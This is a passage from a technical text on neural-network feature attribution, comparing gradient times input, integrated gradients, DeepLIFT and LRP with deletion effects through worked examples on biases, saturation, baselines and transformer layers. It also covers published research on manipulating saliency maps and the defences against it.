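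In 2014, Haufe's group proposed a simple way to meet the condition for linear models. It replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the model's score across the data set. In the toy example the score is $z$, so the covariances are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Brain-imaging researchers use this correction routinely, for example in the study with the head-motion example and in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. The correction requires a representative data set, and it gives one number per input for the whole data set, not for a particular patient or picture. It also can't predict the effect of deleting an input. Its value of 0 for $x_2$ would suggest that deleting $x_2$ is harmless, but the deletion makes the model guess in half of all cases.

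Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the correction to individual inputs and non-linear models. Their method fits a linear function to the model around the input, then computes the covariance of each input with that function, counting nearby data points more heavily. On artificial images of simple shapes in correlated noise, it gave fewer false attributions than the established methods. They also derive an attribution of exactly zero for the suppressor in a three-input example, but the derivation uses covariances over the whole data set. Within a very small neighbourhood, smoothly distributed data points scatter almost equally in all directions, so the covariances become proportional to the linear function's weights and the suppressor's attribution is again nonzero.

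## Why the two measures differ in non-linear networks

Many image networks use only ReLUs, and such a network is closer to a linear classifier than it looks. A ReLU is active when the total it receives, a weighted sum plus a constant called its bias, is positive. For a fixed set of active units, every step of the computation is linear, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Near an input $x$,

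$$f(z) = A \cdot z + c$$

The slopes $A$ and the constant $c$ stay the same until the input changes enough to switch some unit on or off. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with a different $A$ and $c$ for each piece.

This section uses a baseline of zero throughout, so gradient times input gives input $i$ the attribution $A_i x_i$. These attributions sum to exactly $A \cdot x$, as they do for a linear classifier. But they leave out $c$, and setting an input to zero may move $x$ into another piece, where $A$ and $c$ are different.

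### Crossing into another piece

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2$$

At (2, 1), the units output 2 and 1, and the score is 3. Both units are active, so the formula for this piece is $2(z_1 + z_2 - 1) - (z_1 - z_2) = z_1 + 3z_2 - 2$. The slopes are 1 and 3, so gradient times input gives 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

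Deleting $x_2$ moves the input to (2, 0). Both units stay active and the score falls from 3 to 0, so the estimate of 3 is exact. Deleting $x_1$ moves the input to (0, 1), where the sum entering the second unit is −1, so that unit switches off. The formula for two active units would give a score of 1 there, but the actual score is 0. The deletion effect is therefore 3, while the estimate was 2.

The error always has this form. If $z'$ is the input after deleting a region $R$, then

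$$D(R) - \hat D(R) = (A \cdot z' + c) - f(z')$$

which is the gap between the old formula, extended to the new input, and the true score there. A deletion that switches no unit has no error. In a network for photographs, covering a whole object will almost certainly switch many.

As $x_1$ falls from 2 to 0, the slope is 1 until $x_1$ reaches 1, where the second unit switches off, and 2 after that. The average slope in the earlier path formula is therefore 1.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the true effect of 3.

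### What bias terms take away

The attributions in this example add up to 5, but the score is 3. The difference of −2 is the constant $c$, which comes from the bias of −1 in the first unit. Without that bias, the slopes and the products would be the same, and the products would add up to the score at (2, 1), which would be 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this for every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every sum in the network by $\alpha$, so no unit switches and $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

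$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

For networks with biases $t_k$, they treat each bias as one more input and get

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k t_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial t_k}$$

In the example, the bias is −1 and the score's slope with respect to it is 2, which accounts for the −2.

For a linear classifier, leaving out the constant is fairly harmless because it is the same for every image. In a ReLU network, $c$ depends on which units are active, so it varies from image to image and can carry information about them. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a model using only this term still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, whereas guessing among the 100 classes would get about 1% right.

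Many networks also have implicit biases from batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using averages collected during training. In a trained network, subtracting those averages has the same effect as adding a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" proposes reporting the biases' contributions alongside the inputs'. In a convolutional layer, each bias acts at every position of the image, so its contributions form a map that can be laid over the picture. The input and bias contributions together add up exactly to the score. The FullGrad map does not, because it takes absolute values and rescales each layer before adding. According to the review, it also drops the biases of fully connected layers.

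Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no map with one number per input can satisfy completeness while staying constant within each linear piece. The gradient map is constant within a piece but leaves out $c$, while integrated gradients satisfies completeness but varies within a piece. Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients gives 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), which is in the same piece.

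They find this counter-intuitive because the score responds more strongly to $x_1$ at both points. The objection is good if an attribution should measure sensitivity, but weaker if it should measure the effect of deletion. At each point, setting either input to zero makes the score 0, so deleting either one has the same effect.

One can also train the network without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, did this with three well-known image networks, using ImageNet photographs. They point out that without biases the slopes are the same at every brightness of the image, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input and requires one gradient instead of the usual 20 to 300. The table shows how often the right class was among the network's top five predictions, and the average relative difference between the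 two attribution methods.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Accuracy without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Difference between methods, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference between methods, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last row come from computing the integral numerically. Training without biases lowers accuracy surprisingly little, considering how much information the bias term can carry. The two findings are compatible because a network trained with biases uses them, while one trained without them can learn to do the same work with its weights. Hesse and colleagues suspect that some form of averaging within layers compensates for the missing biases, and they advise checking the loss of accuracy for each new model.

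Even without biases, gradient times input can misestimate the effect of deleting part of the input. In the toy network without its bias, deleting $x_1$ lowers the score from 5 to 2, an effect of 3, but the estimate is still 2. Without biases, fading the whole image doesn't switch any unit on or off, but deleting one part can, because it changes the balance between the inputs.

### Saturation and thresholds

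The errors can go in either direction, and a score with one input is enough to show both. The first case is

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

This score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the slope is 0, so gradient times input is 0. Deleting the input lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the deletion effect is 1. This problem is usually called saturation. The example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients.

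At $x = 2$ the linear formula is $f(z) = 0 \cdot z + 1$, so the entire score comes from the constant. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore attribute the 1 to the outer constant, and they see it as an advantage that the answer doesn't depend on a baseline. But this attributes the score to a parameter of the network and to no part of the input, although the score would be 0 without the input.

The opposite error occurs when an input has to pass a threshold before it has any effect:

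$$f(x) = \max(0,\; x - 10)$$

At $x = 12$, the slope is 1, so gradient times input is 12, but the score is only 2, and deleting the input can't lower it by more than that. The bias of −10 accounts for the difference. The relative error is larger closer to the threshold. At $x = 10.1$, gradient times input is 10.1, but deleting the input lowers the score by only 0.1. At $x = 9.9$, both are zero. Between these two points, gradient times input therefore jumps by about 10, while the score changes by only 0.1.

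A deep network contains many units of both kinds, so the direction of the error can differ from one pixel to the next.

With several inputs, the two measures can still agree on the effect of deleting any single input when the function is saturated. In $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), either input alone keeps the output at 1, so deleting one has no effect, and gradient times input is also zero for each. The measures differ only when both inputs are deleted together, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 although the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero.

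### Changing the slope at each unit

One remedy for a misleading slope at the input is to keep the backward pass but use a different slope at each non-linearity. Ancona and colleagues show that two methods with quite different origins do this. Backpropagation multiplies weights and slopes along every path from the score to the input. Suppose a unit receives the sum $s$ and outputs $\sigma(s)$, and let $\bar s$ be the sum it receives when the whole input is at the baseline. The methods differ only in the slope they use for the unit.

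| Method | Slope used at each non-linearity |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(s)$ |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | $\sigma(s)/s$ |
| DeepLIFT | $\big(\sigma(s) - \sigma(\bar s)\big)/(s - \bar s)$ |

The second row is for ε-LRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that adds a tiny number ε to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the ordinary slope, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. So in ReLU networks the method reduces to gradient times input, apart from the effect of ε, and has the same problems with saturation and thresholds.

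With other non-linearities, the ratio can be better or much worse than the slope. The hyperbolic tangent flattens for large sums. At $s = 2$ its slope is only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.48, which is the average slope between 0 and 2. The sigmoid doesn't pass through zero, so its ratio becomes very large for small sums. At $s = 0.01$ the sigmoid outputs about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, although the slope is never above 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoids, concentrating the attributions on a few pixels. Deng and colleagues list the same formula for ε-LRP and gradient times input, which can't be right for such networks.

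DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the unit's sum at the baseline and its sum at the input. In the saturation example, the sum $1 - x$ goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, and the unit's output goes from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the weights along the route, −1 and −1, and by the input's distance of 2 from the baseline gives an attribution of 1. In the threshold example, the sum goes from −10 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the average slope is 1/6 and the attribution is 12/6 = 2. Both attributions match the deletion effect. This is the advantage that *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) claims for DeepLIFT: it works where the gradient is zero and doesn't place misleading importance on biases.

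However, with a single input, every complete method must assign that input the whole deletion effect, because no other input can receive part of it. The two-unit network from the start of this section is a harder test.

| At (2, 1), score 3 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletions | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |

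DeepLIFT's attributions add up to the correct total, but they don't match the effects of deleting inputs one at a time. Its averages describe what happens when the whole input moves to the baseline, and in this example they predict the effect of deleting $x_1$ alone less accurately than the plain slope does.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in this table because the network has one hidden layer. As the input moves in a straight line to the baseline, the sum entering each hidden unit also changes at a constant rate, so both methods average the same slopes. A second layer breaks the agreement. For

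$$f = \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

at (3, 1), DeepLIFT gives 2 and −1, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5. In the experiments of Ancona and colleagues, the two were usually close, so DeepLIFT works as a fast approximation of integrated gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, every sum is zero at the zero baseline, the DeepLIFT slope becomes $\sigma(s)/s$, and all four methods in this part of the section (the three slope rules and integrated gradients) give the same attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues accordingly put the practical difference between DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation down to biases.

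DeepLIFT fails when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0, x_2)$, which equals 2 × 2 = 4 at (3, 2). The chain rule for a product holds one factor fixed while differentiating the other, so DeepLIFT attributes the full 4 to each input, and the attributions add up to 8 instead of 4. Networks with gates, such as the long short-term memory networks once common for text, contain many such products.

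### A theorem about complete attributions

DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values all start from gradient times input or end up near it in simple cases. Taimeskhanov and Garreau claim that three properties explain this: completeness, zero attribution for inputs that never matter, and the rule for weighted sums. These properties determine the attributions of a linear classifier. For smooth scores, attributions with these properties equal gradient times input plus a remainder.

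The proof is short. Pick a point $x_0$ and write the score as its first-order approximation at $x_0$ plus a rest, $r$. By the rule for weighted sums, the attribution of the score is the attribution of the linear part plus the attribution of $r$. The three properties force the attribution of the linear part, as they do for any linear classifier. If $a(f)$ is the list of attributions for the score $f$ at the input $x$, then

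$$a(f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - b) + a(r)$$

With $x_0 = x$, the first term is gradient times input.

To limit the size of the remainder, they need more conditions. All input values must lie between 0 and 1, and the score must have continuous second derivatives. The attribution method must also be stable, in the sense that changing the score by at most $\delta$ everywhere changes the list of attributions by at most $L\delta$, measured as the length of a vector. Under these conditions,

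$$\|a(r)\| \le \frac{L\, d\, M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $M$ is the largest curvature of the score anywhere in the allowed range. For a linear score, $M = 0$ and the remainder vanishes.

For real networks, the bound is far too loose to be useful. It is at least $dM$, because $L$ is at least 2. If a score depends on only one input and goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, completeness requires an attribution of 2, although the score never exceeds 1 in size. For the score $x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$, on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, gradient times input is 2, the complete attribution is 1, and the remainder has size 1. The curvature is 2 and there are 150,528 inputs, so the bound is at least 301,056, almost all of which comes from inputs that have no effect on the score.

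The stability condition also excludes integrated gradients, the best-known method with the three properties. Consider the score

$$0.01 \sin\big(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

which is never larger than 0.01. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are always equal, so the slopes are 100 and −100 all the way, and these are the attributions. By making the wave smaller and faster, one can get attributions as large as one likes from a score as small as one likes, so no $L$ works. Shapley values do meet the condition, because they average differences between scores and never use slopes. For integrated gradients, a direct calculation of how far the slopes can drift along the path gives a remainder of at most $M\sqrt{d}/2$. That is about 194 times $M$ for the same image, which is better but still a long way from 1.

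ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with bends where the pieces meet, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest replacing the network with a smoothed copy and reducing the smoothing to zero. The attributions can converge in this limit, and Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, relates the integrated gradients of ReLU networks to those of copies that use softplus. However, the theorem's bound grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, because the curvature at each bend does too.

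Taimeskhanov and Garreau also cite Hesse and colleagues as showing that the common methods behave like gradient times input in deep ReLU networks. The measurements support this only for networks without biases. With biases, gradient times input differed from integrated gradients by an average of between 79% and 98%, so the remainder was large.

Another reason not to read the theorem as a defence of gradient times input is that the point $x_0$ is arbitrary. The same bound holds for slopes taken at the baseline or at an unrelated image. The theorem does show that methods with the three properties can differ only in how they attribute the non-linear part of the score.

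### Tiny changes that rewrite the map

Curvature has another consequence. Take the score

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.001 \sin(1000\,x_2)$$

The second term never changes the score by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between 1 and −1. At $x_2 = 0.99903$ the term crosses zero while rising, and gradient times input for $x_2$ is 0.999. If $x_2$ increases by 0.00314, the term crosses zero again while falling, so gradient times input becomes −1.002 although the score is unchanged. The deletion effect of $x_2$ is zero at both points.

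Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, show that trained image networks allow the same thing on a large scale. They chose a photograph, such as one of a dog, and a target map, such as that of a cat picture. They then used a few thousand steps of gradient descent to search for a slightly altered photograph whose map matched the target while the network's output stayed the same. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero, which would have stalled the search, so they searched with softplus units instead and tested the result on the original network.

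"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" attacked six methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, with 100 images each. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but their attribution maps closely resembled the target maps. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by about a thousandth. One target was a picture of a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated, and the altered photograph's map reproduced it.

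Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image. The image hardly changed, so nearly all the change in the map must have come from the gradient. The gradient is constant within a linear piece of the network, so the altered photographs must lie in different pieces from the originals, with a great many boundaries between pieces within a distance too small to see.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same score as the photograph form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface is flat, moving along it leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. On a sharply curved surface, a short move can turn the gradient almost anywhere. They prove that the change in direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. For a network of softplus units,

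$$\text{softplus}_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta s}\big)$$

the curvature is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. A large $\beta$ brings softplus close to the ReLU, and the limit on the change disappears.

The proof suggests computing the map with softplus units and a small $\beta$, while leaving the network itself unchanged. A $\beta$ of about 1 recovered the original maps from the manipulated photographs and made new attacks much harder, even for an attacker who knew about the defense. This method needs one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad, which offers similar protection, averages the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image. However, the softplus map describes a somewhat different network. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a unit that receives a sum of 0 outputs 0.69 instead of 0.

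The attack shows that the slope can depend heavily on exactly where the input lies, which is a serious weakness for estimating the effect of a change as large as a deletion. It does not show that ordinary photographs have arbitrary maps, because somebody has to search for the alteration. The attack also worked on integrated gradients, one of the six methods, which averages slopes along a path. Occlusion was not among the six and has no slopes to manipulate, but it isn't immune in principle, because a photograph could be altered to keep its own score and still give unusual scores once a part is covered.

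### Attention and normalization in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not linear in pieces. They multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they divide by others. To see what this does to the attributions, it helps to return to the argument about biases. For any smooth score, with or without biases,

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\alpha x)\Big|_{\alpha = 1}$$

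The gradient times input attributions sum to the rate at which the score grows when the whole input is scaled up. If scaling the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the score by $\alpha^k$, the sum is $k$ times the score. Hesse and colleagues prove that integrated gradients then equals gradient times input divided by $k$. A product of two quantities that each scale with the input has $k = 2$, so its attributions add up to twice its value.

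Normalization has $k = 0$, meaning that doubling its input leaves its output unchanged. A transformer repeatedly takes the list of numbers that represents a word, usually subtracts their average, and divides by a measure of their size. If a network normalizes each word vector before doing anything else with it, the score doesn't depend on that vector's length. Gradient times input, summed over the numbers in the vector, is then zero for every word, or very nearly zero in real networks, which add a tiny constant to the divisor. Most designs also pass an unnormalized copy of the vector around each layer, so their attribution maps are not blank, but the part of the gradient that passes through a normalization still gives a sum of zero when multiplied by that normalization's input.

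Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also has difficulties here. The score is the same at every brightness except very close to zero, where the tiny constant matters, so a sum over 50 evenly spaced points will miss most of the change.

A common fix treats the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. For example, suppose the inputs are 3 and 4, both are divided by the vector's length, 5, and the score is the first result, 0.6.

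| Score 0.6 | $x_1 = 3$ | $x_2 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Divisor held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Single deletions | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Holding the divisor constant restores the sum and gives the right deletion effect for $x_1$, but it also removes the effect of $x_2$. In fact, $x_2$ lowers the score by making the divisor larger, and deleting it raises the score to 1. The plain gradient estimates this effect well.

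Attention, the other main component, is a weighted average. To update one word, the network scores how well each word matches it, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the words' values using those weights. Suppose two words have the numbers 2 and 1, and each number is both the word's score and its value. The weights are then 0.731 and 0.269, and the average is 1.731.

| Score 1.731 | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Sum |
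|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.855 | 0.072 | 1.928 |
| Weights held constant | 1.462 | 0.269 | 1.731 |
| Single deletions | 1.000 | −0.031 | 0.969 |

Gradient times input gives attributions that sum to more than the score because scaling up the input both raises the values and shifts the weights towards the larger value. With the weights held constant, only the values change, and the attributions sum to the score. Neither row predicts the effect of deletions well, because setting the first word to zero raises the second word's weight from 0.269 to 0.731, which offsets part of the drop in the score.

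After both repairs, a transformer with ReLUs is piecewise linear again, and its attributions add up to the score apart from the biases. Many transformers use a smooth variant of the ReLU, $\sigma(s)$, which multiplies each sum $s$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $s$. Holding that number, $\sigma(s)/s$, constant is the rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. The ratio stays finite near $s = 0$ because $\sigma(0) = 0$. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers are built from repairs of this kind.

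Restoring the sum in this way means choosing which inputs get credit. In a product of two factors, a factor held constant gets none. Holding the attention weights constant therefore gives all the credit to the words whose values the network averages, and none to the words that determined the weights. Suppose a prompt lists two names and then asks for the second. The word "second" may matter only because it directs attention to the right name. Its attribution within that attention layer is then zero, although replacing it could change the answer.

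## The choice of what replaces the deleted part

If we replace "second" with "first" in that prompt, the network should answer with the other name, but if we replace it with a row of zeros, nobody can say what the right answer is. The two ways of deleting the word can have different deletion effects, because a deletion effect compares the input with one particular alternative. We can read the effect as the deleted part's contribution only if we assume that the replacement removes the part's information and does nothing else.

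Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline only simulates absence. It is a valid input value, so a missing pixel is indistinguishable from one that happens to have that colour. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice, and justify it by arguing that a network's scores are usually near zero when every input is zero. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that little can be inferred from this about an image with only one part blacked out.

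The choice of replacement matters even for a linear classifier, where gradient times input has no approximation error. Here is the earlier four-input example with a second baseline.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Value | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Attribution with baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | −4 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Attribution with baseline (1, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

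Input 1 was the strongest evidence for the class and now gets zero attribution, because it already equals its baseline. Input 3 had zero attribution and now counts against the class, because its weight is positive and its value is below the baseline. The two rows have different sums because the baseline's score rises from 0 to 0.5. Each row gives the exact change in score when an input is replaced with that row's baseline value, so no experiment on the classifier can show that one of them is wrong.

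### Constant colours, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi give formulas for three ways to replace pixel $u$ under a mask value $m_u$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{constant:}\quad & m_u x_u + (1-m_u)\,\mu \\
\text{noise:}\quad & m_u x_u + (1-m_u)\,\eta_u \\
\text{blur:}\quad & \int g_{\sigma_0(1-m_u)}(v-u)\,x_v\,dv
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu$ is an average colour, $\eta_u$ is a separate random number for each pixel, and $g_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weighting of width $\sigma$, with a maximum width $\sigma_0$ of 10 pixels. (The paper prints the width as $\sigma_0 m_u$, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps.)

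Replacing the deleted part with a constant $\mu$ gives a mask derivative of $(x_u - \mu)$ times the slope, which is gradient times input with $\mu$ as the baseline. Replacing it with noise gives $(x_u - \eta_u)$ times the slope, so the map changes with every draw. Averaging over many draws gives the difference between $x_u$ and the mean of the noise, times the slope, because the slope at $m = 1$ is computed on the intact image and is the same for every draw. If the noise is centred on the average colour, this average is the same map as for a constant $\mu$ equal to that colour.

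Replacing an input with random noise can have a different measured effect from replacing it with the noise's mean. Take the score $x^2$ at $x = 1$. If the noise is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the score never changes, so the deletion effect is 0. Replacing the input with the noise's mean, 0, lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the effect is 1. Gradient times input gives 2 in both cases.

Blur behaves differently because the mask controls the width of the blur instead of mixing two images. A very narrow blur leaves the image practically unchanged, so the slope at $m_u = 1$ is zero and no factor of the form $x - b$ appears.

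One can instead mix the image with a blurred copy. The gradient is then multiplied by the pixel's value minus its blurred value. This difference is large at edges and in fine texture but zero in the middle of an evenly coloured area, so a cloudless sky would get no attribution however much the score depended on it. Blurring also leaves some information in the image. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what photographs showed after the whole image was blurred.

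### Replacements that fit the rest of the image

A generative model can inpaint the gap, which means drawing something that suits the surroundings. A related approach averages the output over many plausible replacements, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for image patches in 2017. Ancona and colleagues judge that method extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed baseline. The deletion effect becomes

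$$D(R) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{R \leftarrow z})\big]$$

where $z$ varies over the values that are plausible given everything outside $R$. To first order, only the mean of $z$ matters, and the estimate is the sum over $R$ of $x_i - \bar z_i$ times the slope. One backward pass still provides all the slopes, but each region needs its own $\bar z$, because the plausible values depend on which pixels remain. The estimate for two neighbouring patches is then no longer the sum of the estimates for each.

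Replacing a deleted input with values that are plausible given the other inputs can make evidence redundant even in a linear classifier, which can't happen with a fixed baseline. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, both 1 or both −1 with equal probability, and the score is $x_1 + x_2$. At (1, 1), the only plausible replacement for $x_1$ is 1, so deleting it has no effect, and the same holds for $x_2$. Deleting both lowers the average score from 2 to 0. With a baseline of zero, each input would receive an attribution of 1.

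| Replacement | Factor that multiplies the slope at $m = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Constant colour $\mu$ | $x - \mu$ |
| One draw of noise | $x - \eta$ |
| Noise, averaged over draws | $x$ minus the mean of the noise |
| Blur of increasing width | 0 |
| Mixing with a blurred copy | $x$ minus the blurred copy |
| Mixing with an inpainted image | $x$ minus the inpainted image |
| Averaging over plausible values | $x$ minus their mean, computed for each region |

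### Black pixels

In a photograph of a black cat on snow, if black is encoded as zero and zero is also the baseline, then $x_i - b_i = 0$ throughout the cat's fur, and gradient times input is zero there whatever the gradient. Occlusion with black squares has the same problem, since a black square on black fur doesn't change the image. Both methods correctly give zero as the effect of this replacement, but the replacement doesn't delete the cat.

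If the baseline is another constant, pixels of that colour get no credit instead. More generally, at equal slopes the factor $x - b$ gives more credit to values farther from the baseline, as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes for integrated gradients. For gradient times input, averaging the maps for a black and a white baseline gives exactly the map for a mid-grey baseline, because the average of $x - 0$ and $x - 1$ is $x - 0.5$. Mid-grey pixels then get no credit.

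In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, the scaling of the pixels determines whether a zero baseline lets the background receive attribution. The empty centre of a 0 is good evidence that the digit is a 0. Ancona and colleagues scaled the pixels from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, so their zero baseline was mid-grey and the background could receive attribution. In one of their maps, integrated gradients gave the empty centre high values. Had they scaled the pixels from 0 to 1, the zero baseline would have matched the background and the centre would have received no attribution. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, chose to replace digit pixels with the background value because they expected the average colour to mark the whole background as important.

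### Adding a constant to every input

If we subtract 1 from each input of the four-input classifier and add the sum of the weights, 4.5, to its constant, every score stays the same, and so do the classifier's decisions. In our example, the inputs become (0, 3, −1, −0.5) and the score is still −0.5. But with zero as the baseline, the attributions change from (2, −4, 0, 1.5) to (0, −3, −0.5, −1.5), and input 4 switches from evidence for the class to evidence against it.

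Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did this with a neural network. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for values from −1 to 0. If the inputs move by $s$, changing each first-layer bias $t$ to $t - w \cdot s$ cancels the shift before it reaches the first nonlinearity. The two networks have the same weights and outputs, and both were right 98.3% of the time. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient times input maps were not. In the second network, zero stands for white, so the pure white pixels of the stroke now can't receive any attribution.

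Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should not react to a change that makes no difference to the model. The defence is that the baseline has changed. Zero in the shifted coding is 1 in the original, so the two maps compare the digit with a black image and a white one. If the baseline moves along with the input, the shift cancels:

$$(x + s) - (b + s) = x - b$$

Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline passed their first test for this reason. It failed when they added a checkerboard instead of a single number, because they used the smallest pixel value in the data as a uniform baseline and did not add the checkerboard to it. I think the defence succeeds for the formula, but it doesn't excuse software that uses zero regardless of what zero represents.

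A malicious developer could exploit such software. Kindermans and colleagues chose a drawing of a cat, $a$, as the map they wanted, and solved for the shift that produces it:

$$s = \frac{a}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

Multiplying $x + s$ by the slope gives $a$. The researchers limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and the map still showed a cat. In the original coding, this amounts to using a baseline with the cat drawn into it. Anyone who looked at the images would notice the trick, but the researchers add that a similar one might go undetected in audio or text.

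Of the reference points tested, only one, computed from the covariances in the data, worked under all of these shifts. It is similar to the covariance correction that Haufe's group proposed for linear models.

### When the network responds to the mask

A replacement may remove too little, and it may also add something to the input. A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in most training sets, and the network's output may be a response to the square.

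Fong and Vedaldi ran into this problem when the masks they optimised added swirls to a cup and marks to the sky. They found that constant colours and noise cause such artefacts more easily than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts. They thought the network would almost never be given such images in normal use. To check that their final masks didn't depend on these effects, they smoothed the masks, turned them into on-or-off regions and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The class probability fell quickly whether they used blur, a constant colour or noise, although they had learned the masks with blur alone. This result supports the regions they found, but not the exact size of any drop in probability.

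Jain and colleagues studied the problem by comparing a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S. The transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and removed patches one after another, in random order or with the most or least salient first. For the ResNet they blacked the patches out. For the transformer they left out the corresponding tokens, so its layers processed only the remaining ones.

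The ResNet changed its answers rapidly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the image's contents. With half missing, they shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer kept its answer much longer, and when it changed, it usually moved to a related class. Filling the removed patches with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels instead of black made little difference for the ResNet. Blur reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

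Some changes of answer are legitimate, because a mask removes real information and even the patches ranked "least salient" may matter. But Jain and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out, and that network changed its answers far less often. The visible patches therefore contained enough evidence for a network of this design. The "crossword puzzle" answers also suggest that the black squares themselves affected the predictions, since a photograph with black squares scattered over it looks like a crossword.

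The comparison with the transformer is harder to interpret because it changes both the network and the deletion method. In an additional test, the transformer was much more stable than the ResNet even with blacked-out patches, and leaving out the tokens made it more stable still. But black patches can still mislead a vision transformer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows one that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible.

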